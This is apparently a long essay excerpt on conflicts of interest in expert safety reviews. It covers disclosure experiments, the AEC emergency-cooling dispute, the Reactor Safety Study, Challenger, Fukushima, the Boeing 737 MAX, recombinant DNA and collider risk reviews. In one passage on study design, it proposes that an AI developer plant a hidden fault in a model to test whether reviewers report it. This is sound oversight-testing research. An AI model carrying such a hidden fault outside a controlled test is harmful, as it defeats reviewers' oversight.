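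The students were strangers playing for small sums, with no reputation to lose. Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But advisers can earn a reputation for honesty only if clients eventually learn what was in the jar.

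Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite research on laws that require drug companies to disclose what they pay doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Fewer prescriptions are not necessarily an improvement, since some patients need the drugs.

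Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting conflicts of interest. In later experiments, advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This is more promising than relying on the public to discount advice correctly. A resident who learns that a reactor's safety reviewer owns shares in the operator can't tell whether to double the reviewer's risk estimate or multiply it by a hundred. In the earlier model of biased advice, even someone who knows the exact size of the bias can't recover everything the expert left out.

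### How far this applies to catastrophes

The studies all compared the conflicted expert's report with something else, such as a second pollution reading, another agency's rating of the same bond or the coins in the jar. Nobody can take a second reading of the chance that a reactor will melt down, which probably makes distortion easier because the expert is less likely to be caught. Duflo and her colleagues found tentative evidence that the risk of being caught matters. At plants still under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if someone had recently re-checked their work.

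On the other hand, a leading nuclear engineer has much more to lose from a scandal than a cheap auditor in Gujarat. The rating agencies had valuable reputations too, and S&P's ratings moved by only a fifth of a category. Still, a small distortion can matter when a plant is close to a regulator's limit. And if S&P's analysts leaned towards issuers even though defaults eventually expose bad ratings, concern for reputation is unlikely to prevent bias where mistakes may never come to light.

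Only some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. A government could assign safety reviewers at random and pay them from a common fund that the company contributes to. It could also have a second laboratory repeat some of the tests on a valve or an AI model. But it couldn't re-check the final risk estimate this way, or pay reviewers according to its accuracy. Duflo and her colleagues argue that their reforms depended on each other, since a plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. Changing who pays might therefore achieve much less than the 80% reduction in Gujarat.

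### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how payment affects safety reviewers without knowing the true risk. They would give similar reviewers the same safety case, the document in which a company argues that its system is safe, and randomly assign who pays them. The company would hire some of the reviewers and could offer them more work later. A common fund would pay the rest. If the reviewers hired by the company consistently reported lower risks, payment would be the likely reason, although the researchers still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth.

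To test whether being paid by the party under review changes what experts report, researchers could plant flaws in a safety case, such as a wrong failure rate for a pump or a missing test result. They could then count how many flaws were reported by experts paid by that party and how many by experts paid by someone else. Duflo and her colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. An AI developer could likewise train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether reviewers report it.

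The study would probably need about 70 reviewers. Suppose independently paid reviewers report 60% of the planted flaws and company-hired reviewers report 45%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 170 independent attempts in each group. If each reviewer faced ten flaws, 35 reviewers in each group would make 350 attempts, which should be enough even if some reviewers are better than others.

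Making the incentives realistic would be harder. Reviewers who knew they were in an experiment would probably behave better than usual, so researchers would have to plant the flaws in real reviews, with reviewers agreeing in advance to occasional secret tests, and remove every flaw before anyone relied on the document. The company would also have to be free to drop reviewers it disliked, because the prospect of losing future work is a large part of the pressure on them. Even then, the study would measure only whether reviewers find and report the kinds of flaw its designers thought to plant, which would not include dangers the whole profession had overlooked.

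## Nuclear power, the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

After some accidents and public disputes, investigators have obtained internal documents and compared what specialists told the public with what they told each other. Four of the best-documented cases are American reactors in the early 1970s, the space shuttle Challenger, the Fukushima Daiichi power station and the Boeing 737 MAX. Nobody has tested reviewers by planting flaws in a real reactor's safety case.

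### Emergency cooling and the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power in the United States and decided which reactors were safe enough to license. The few early opinion polls showed strong public support for the technology. The AEC had a stake in the success of its own programme. Congress pressed it to get reactors built, and by 1971 the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to back the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work, says in its official history that AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than that companies would build reactors.

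The most serious of these problems was emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel may melt unless new water reaches it within about a minute. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that molten fuel in the large new reactors might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the reactor and the public. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

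In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested a model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the computer programs behind real emergency cooling systems could be badly wrong, although they didn't prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. The AEC withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria, before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

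Some of the AEC's own experts objected. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who worked on reactor standards, told the task force that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the new criteria. The AEC cancelled the experiments that same June. The laboratory's head of nuclear safety protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core."

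These objections became public because of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its main figures in the dispute were Henry Kendall, a physicist who at first knew little about reactor engineering, and Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. They challenged a reactor near Boston and joined a coalition of citizens' groups. To avoid repeating the argument over every reactor, the AEC held national hearings, which began in January 1972 and lasted 135 days. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the board that took the evidence consisted of AEC employees.

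*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after the hearings and sympathetic to the challengers, describes the testimony of the AEC's experts. The challengers' lawyer asked whether anyone on the task force could not personally support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable were 20% lower, which was within measurement uncertainty, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. The head of the task force disagreed, but admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge said that many colleagues shared his doubts, and read out 28 names.

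The AEC treated these people in different ways. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, asked Oak Ridge to have its scientists testify "fully and without reservation". But Rosen had lost his post overseeing emergency cooling around the time the hearings opened, and Colmar had asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that AEC headquarters was censoring his laboratory's reports, partly to avoid public questions about safety. He later lost that job, though officials denied this was a reprisal. The AEC's lawyers accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

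In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still going on, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. Its final rule, in December 1973, was slightly stricter than the interim criteria, although most of the reactor manufacturers had asked for a weaker one.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate body. Critics had long said the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it was also promoting, but the change also suited people who wanted more reactors. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing.

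The dissenters were right that the AEC did not know whether the systems would work, but they may have overestimated the danger. No commercial reactor has had the sudden break of a main pipe that they feared, and in 1988 the NRC relaxed the required calculations after years of research showed that these were very cautious. This doesn't vindicate the AEC, which had silenced people for pointing out a gap in the evidence that was real at the time.

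### The reactor safety study

The AEC also wanted a number that would reassure people. A 1957 study had estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000, only because reactors had grown larger. The AEC didn't release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for its opponents threatened to sue.

Meanwhile the AEC had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely such accidents were. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, uses a staff member's notebook to describe the agency's motives. A senior manager hoped the new study would "bury" the 1957 one. Commissioner James Ramey quipped that he would oppose the new study if it showed even one death. The commissioners approved the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough estimate that the chance of an accident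 with serious health consequences was one in a million.

Rasmussen's team traced thousands of ways in which valves, pumps, power supplies and people could fail in combination. Their draft, in August 1974, put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, about sixty times the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had long assumed. The study's sponsor had a strong interest in a lower estimate. The team also found that most of the risk came from small leaks and human error rather than the large pipe break that had dominated the hearings.

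The sponsor's influence was much clearer in the executive summary, which compared reactors favourably with fires, dam failures and air crashes. The section grew out of an addition by Ramey, who saw the study's value for public relations. The press release for the final version, published in October 1975, said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. As with company-funded drug trials, a reader who went straight to the conclusions would have been more reassured than the analysis justified.

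After a congressman complained, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included a scientist from the electricity industry's research institute, the former head of the AEC's reactor safety research and Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton. They praised Rasmussen's method. They could not tell whether his accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that he had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also said the report's summary described it poorly. In a response that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

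Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Confusing instrument readings kept the operators from realising that the reactor was losing water. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but they cut it to a trickle. About half of the core melted, although the containment building held and very little radiation escaped.

The accident at Three Mile Island involved the sort of small leak and human error that Rasmussen's team had identified. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, had also argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps. But the company was hardly a reliable judge of risk. It put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than 1 in 400 trillion, an estimate that an AEC adviser called "nonsense". The NRC responded to the accident with stricter training for operators, more attention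 to small failures and more inspectors stationed at plants.

### Challenger

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) bought the space shuttle's booster rockets from Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and hot gas leaking past them could destroy the shuttle. Seven astronauts, one of them the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, relied on NASA and Thiokol to say whether the seals were safe. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and it was one of Thiokol's major customers.

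On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had later found soot past the seals. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. That evening Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, took testimony on what followed and published it in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

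George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, also disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to argue against launching. When they had finished, a senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

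Lund later told the commission that the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove the seals would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and a NASA participant pointed out that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F.

Both sides concentrated on flights with damage. The commission later looked at every flight and found damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. NASA already had the data that might have won the argument, but nobody on the call had put them together.

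Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone aboard. The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know of the engineers' objection. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, knew of Thiokol's concerns but said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass them on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

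The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people how likely a flight was to destroy the shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman found a similar pattern in estimates for the main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident.

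| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The order of the estimates is what one would expect if having a stake in the answer biases judgement, though this is only one set of informal estimates. Feynman suggested two explanations for management's figure but did not claim to know which was right. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the number, in which case they had hardly been listening to their engineers.

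The shuttle did not fly again for over two and a half years. NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office, and an outside panel from the National Research Council audited its risk assessments. These reforms did not prevent the loss of Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam struck its wing during launch, as foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the damage. NASA has since given dissenting engineers formal ways to appeal.

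### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi station and knew far more about it than the officials who inspected it. Neither the company nor the regulator wanted to admit that existing plants were unsafe. Admitting it could have exposed TEPCO to lawsuits and long shutdowns, and would have meant that the regulator's earlier approvals were wrong.

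The main warnings came from earthquake scientists. In 2002 a government research body forecast that a very large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers used the forecast to calculate that water could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Their managers asked a civil engineering society, whose tsunami committee included many people from the power industry, to study the question further, and did not order a sea wall. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel that TEPCO was ignoring a huge tsunami in 869 that had left deposits far inland. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

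The tsunami came four days later and was about 14 metres high. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. Officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, far more than radiation is known to have caused.

Japan's parliament set up its own commission, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. It found that the regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In the 1990s, a government safety body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, decided that they need not, and then asked the power companies to write the justification. The regulator ignored several requests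 for evidence of this, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the industry ministry, and limited the new authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority can require old plants to meet new standards. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

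Japanese courts have been more forgiving of TEPCO than the commission was. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, after lower courts had found that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. That standard of evidence is reasonable for sending someone to prison but too demanding for managing a reactor, since a company can move some generators uphill without being sure that a flood is coming.

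### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, its regulator, the FAA, decided which safety rules applied and which parts of the work it would check itself. For the rest, it relied on a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. A member of the unit would examine a Boeing analysis and find, on the FAA's behalf, that the design met the rules. The FAA had previously appointed such people individually and dealt with them directly, but since 2009 Boeing had chosen and managed them.

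Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training. It had agreed to pay one customer, Southwest Airlines, $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need the training. The promise depended partly on software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where each activation could move the tail about four times as far. Important parts of the FAA did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals did not describe it.

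Some people at Boeing saw the danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Neither concern led Boeing to change the design before the aircraft entered service.

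In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157.

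The Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives published its report in September 2020. Its investigators had obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its height. Of the unit members who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey could not show whether the pressure had changed any finding. But the investigators also found that unit members had known about safety problems, including the ten-second test, and not told the FAA. In at least two other cases, one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables and one about protecting the Boeing 787 from lightning, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

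A law passed that December requires the FAA to approve each member of such a unit and give members FAA advisers, and it lets the agency fine supervisors who interfere with members' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and the agency must review new safety-critical features before it can delegate their certification. In February 2024 a group of experts convened under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for retaliation. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

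The FAA nevertheless renewed the unit's authority for three years in 2025, and in July 2026 it fully restored the unit's power to issue airworthiness certificates. The comparison of alternating weeks that preceded that restoration is good evidence about whether the unit notices defects in finished aircraft, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle another design flaw like the one in MCAS, which was present in every 737 MAX built exactly to the approved design.

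### The disasters that did not happen

These cases all come from organisations that got into trouble, which makes them a biased sample. Investigators rarely read the internal memos of a company whose aircraft have never crashed. Large organisations also contain plenty of worried people. If each of a project's 50 engineers has a 5% chance of writing a memo that predicts a serious failure, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, even if the project is no more dangerous than others. A warning in the files therefore isn't enough to show that managers were reckless. One would also need to know how often they overrode similar warnings and nothing happened. The argument over the O-rings went wrong in much the same way, because it left out the flights without damage, which contained most of the information about temperature.

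One way to avoid picking out only the failures is to count every attempt. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If management's figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three nuclear accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The final version of Rasmussen's study had predicted one per 20,000, and at that rate the chance of three or more would have been 4%. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen studied American designs and the Chernobyl reactor was very different. Still, the official estimate was too low in both industries.

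The Onagawa nuclear station was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres for its plant. The two companies had the same regulator, so weak regulation can't fully explain the disaster, but it did leave safety dependent on how careful each company chose to be.

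Delegation has also succeeded. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 777, which entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013. Under the older system then in use, the FAA appointed these employees individually. This fits the view that how work is delegated matters more than whether it is delegated, although a single aircraft model can't prove it.

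Feynman found that NASA tested the shuttle's flight software well. A separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would, and the programmers treated any error the group found as very serious. The group had found only about six. NASA's managers had the same incentives here as with the boosters, so incentives alone don't determine the result. Feynman also noted that management had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they found so few errors.

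### Capture, drift or ignorance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's engineers and managers had slowly come to treat damage to the shuttle's O-rings as normal, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. The joint that the O-rings sealed was not supposed to let any gas through. When it did and the shuttle came back safely, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each such decision made the next one easier. Her account, in which nobody had to break a rule or ignore their conscience, is the main alternative to the view that the managers knowingly gambled with lives.

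Much of the evidence supports her. Boisjoly testified that he too had been comfortable with continued flights in normal temperatures, despite the damage. Feynman reported that officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had burned only a third of the way to the point where a ring would fail. He replied that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so they had no safety factor, just as a bridge has none once a beam has cracked a third of the way through. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gradually came to accept foam loss in the same way.

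Vaughan's explanation is weaker on why the news didn't reach senior managers. People can sincerely come to see a danger as normal and still find it convenient not to mention it. After serious damage in 1985, Mulloy's office placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row, and the most senior shuttle managers didn't know about either the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

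Nobody at the time knew about some of the danger. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used thirty years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage. The first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew, and the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore several times too low. These hindsight figures may be somewhat too high, since at a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of the first 24 flights all succeeding would have been only about 12%. But Benjamin and his co-authors estimate that even a detailed analysis just before Challenger, using what people then knew, would have understated the risk by a factor of about five.

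Fukushima is the strongest case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a shift in policy that the industry deliberately helped to cause. The parliamentary commission documented that power companies lobbied against stricter rules and that the regulator let them write its reasons for not acting. A better regulator might still not have required a higher wall in time, because scientists disagreed about the tsunami forecast. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, partly blamed Japanese habits such as a reluctance to question authority, but American organisations without those habits also ignored their own experts.

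The evidence that Boeing captured the FAA is mixed. FAA managers who overruled their own specialists in the company's favour look captured, at least on those decisions. The failure over MCAS came mainly from concealment, because officials cannot give way to a company over a danger they do not know about. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

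The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the industry had not captured it. The agency had pushed a hesitant industry into nuclear power, and it tightened the emergency cooling rule when most manufacturers wanted it loosened. Its officials slanted what they reported to protect their own programme. NASA had no outside regulator to capture, and on the night before the Challenger launch it put pressure on its contractor, Morton Thiokol.

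Three Mile Island is the clearest case of plain error. The operators misread their instruments, and nobody stood to gain from the mistake. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but the NRC and the industry had no system for collecting and sharing the lessons.

The shuttle figures show roughly how much independence could have helped. Management's estimate of the risk was about a thousand times lower than the engineers', which was perhaps five to ten times lower than the risk Hamlin later calculated. An outsider with no stake in the launch schedule could have closed most of the first gap by talking to the engineers, as Feynman did. Independence would not have closed the second gap, because nobody yet understood everything that could destroy a shuttle.

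## When scientists judge the danger of their own research

Academic scientists can lose a discovery, a grant or the work of a career if someone rules that their experiments are too dangerous, though they rarely have a launch date to meet, as NASA did, or a customer to please, as Thiokol did. Often nobody outside their field understands the experiments well enough to overrule their judgment. Molecular biologists, particle physicists and influenza researchers have all had to judge whether their own work might cause a disaster, and in each case outsiders challenged their conclusions.

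### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks better.

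Researchers seem to have complied, although nobody could have forced them to. The signatories included the inventors of the main technique, who had more to lose from a delay than almost anyone. This is evidence that scientists don't always play down the dangers of their own work, though some signatories hoped that acting first would keep politicians from writing the rules.

Berg and his colleagues then organised a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions where the risk seemed greater, and to keep deferring a few. A handful of lawyers also came, and several accounts credit them with persuading the doubters by explaining that universities could be liable for injured staff. Nobody represented laboratory technicians, environmental groups or people who lived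 near laboratories. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on Asilomar's conclusions for the researchers it supported. That same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for some of the riskier work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, wanted to stop the project. After a second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.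 It also voted to set up a board to study the hazards.

Cambridge's city manager thought that balancing supporters and opponents on the board would create antagonism, so he appointed residents with no stake in the research (City of Cambridge, 1976). They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, and they heard arguments from both sides as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

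In January 1977 the board reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than those of the NIH. A month later the Cambridge City Council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added the board's conditions. Laboratories had to write a manual of procedures and train their staff in it. They also had to put a community representative on their safety committees and try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. A city committee would oversee the laboratories.

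The board therefore largely agreed with the scientists about the danger, but not about who should judge it. It wrote that the value of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept that risk.

The extra precautions probably prevented little harm. Later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. But the board's rules also covered privately funded laboratories, which the federal guidelines did not bind. By 1980 companies wanted to manufacture products with recombinant DNA, and *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had revived the board to study the question. The board's original review delayed research by about seven months, and Harvard was still building its laboratory for part of that time.

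The residents had heard from eminent scientists who opposed the research, and they were free to recommend a ban. Their agreement is at least some evidence that the NIH's rules did not depend on the self-interest of the people who had shaped them. Even Vellucci voted for the ordinance. The residents may still have merely deferred to the scientists who favoured the research, whose argument was more polished, according to Cambridge Day.

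### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. As it neared completion in 1999, people asked in letters and newspaper articles whether it could destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a *strangelet*, a hypothetical speck of matter that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate.

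In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough and have a negative charge, and the collider to produce them. The physicists thought each of these unlikely. They added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been striking the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter.

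Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar argument about stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* If collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would fall into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often. The physicists concluded that the risk was at most 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which they called a "safe and stringent upper bound."

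The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that this bound was not obviously small. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He did the same with the Brookhaven panel's bounds, which varied with how cautiously the panel modelled strangelets.

| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Source | Expected deaths at the bound |
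|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion | Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |
| 2 in 100 million | CERN physicists, main bound | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 |

The first version of the panel's report was even looser, describing bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel removed the phrase and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again.

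He later suggested how such capable physicists might have made this mistake. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet there, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance (1/*e*) of surviving. So the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

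Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a point, because the bound is an upper limit and the true risk could be zero. Kent agreed that it was zero if current theory was right. Someone who gave the theory a 99.9% chance of being right could multiply 120 deaths by 0.001 and get an upper limit of 0.12 deaths, provided the bound still held if the theory failed. Kent warned that it might not, since both arguments shared some assumptions. He mainly objected that the physicists had presented the bound as sufficient by itself. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

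Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before such experiments, and experts with no stake in them to join the debate. He suggested a limit far below 1 in a million billion a year, by analogy with British rules on radioactive waste. Independent experts may be scarce, though, and Kent himself thanked CERN for financial support in his paper.

### The cosmic-ray argument for the Large Hadron Collider

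The same dispute arose again over CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva. Under some theories, it could create microscopic black holes. A CERN panel concluded in 2003 that these would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. But nobody had ever observed a black hole evaporating, and in 2004 the physicist William Unruh co-wrote a paper calling the general case for evaporation an open question, though he still thought it was almost certainly real. CERN commissioned a new review, which appeared in 2008.

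Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made a safety argument that did not depend on black holes evaporating. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. The collider's two main experiments would together produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, and both still exist.

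The argument has a gap, which the review acknowledged. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano worked on this problem for months. Taking their results together with the rest of the review, an LHC black hole could destroy the Earth only if all of the following were true:

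- Space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. Otherwise the collider could not make black holes at all.
- The black holes do not evaporate, and do not decay back into the kinds of particle that made them, as quantum mechanics implies they should.
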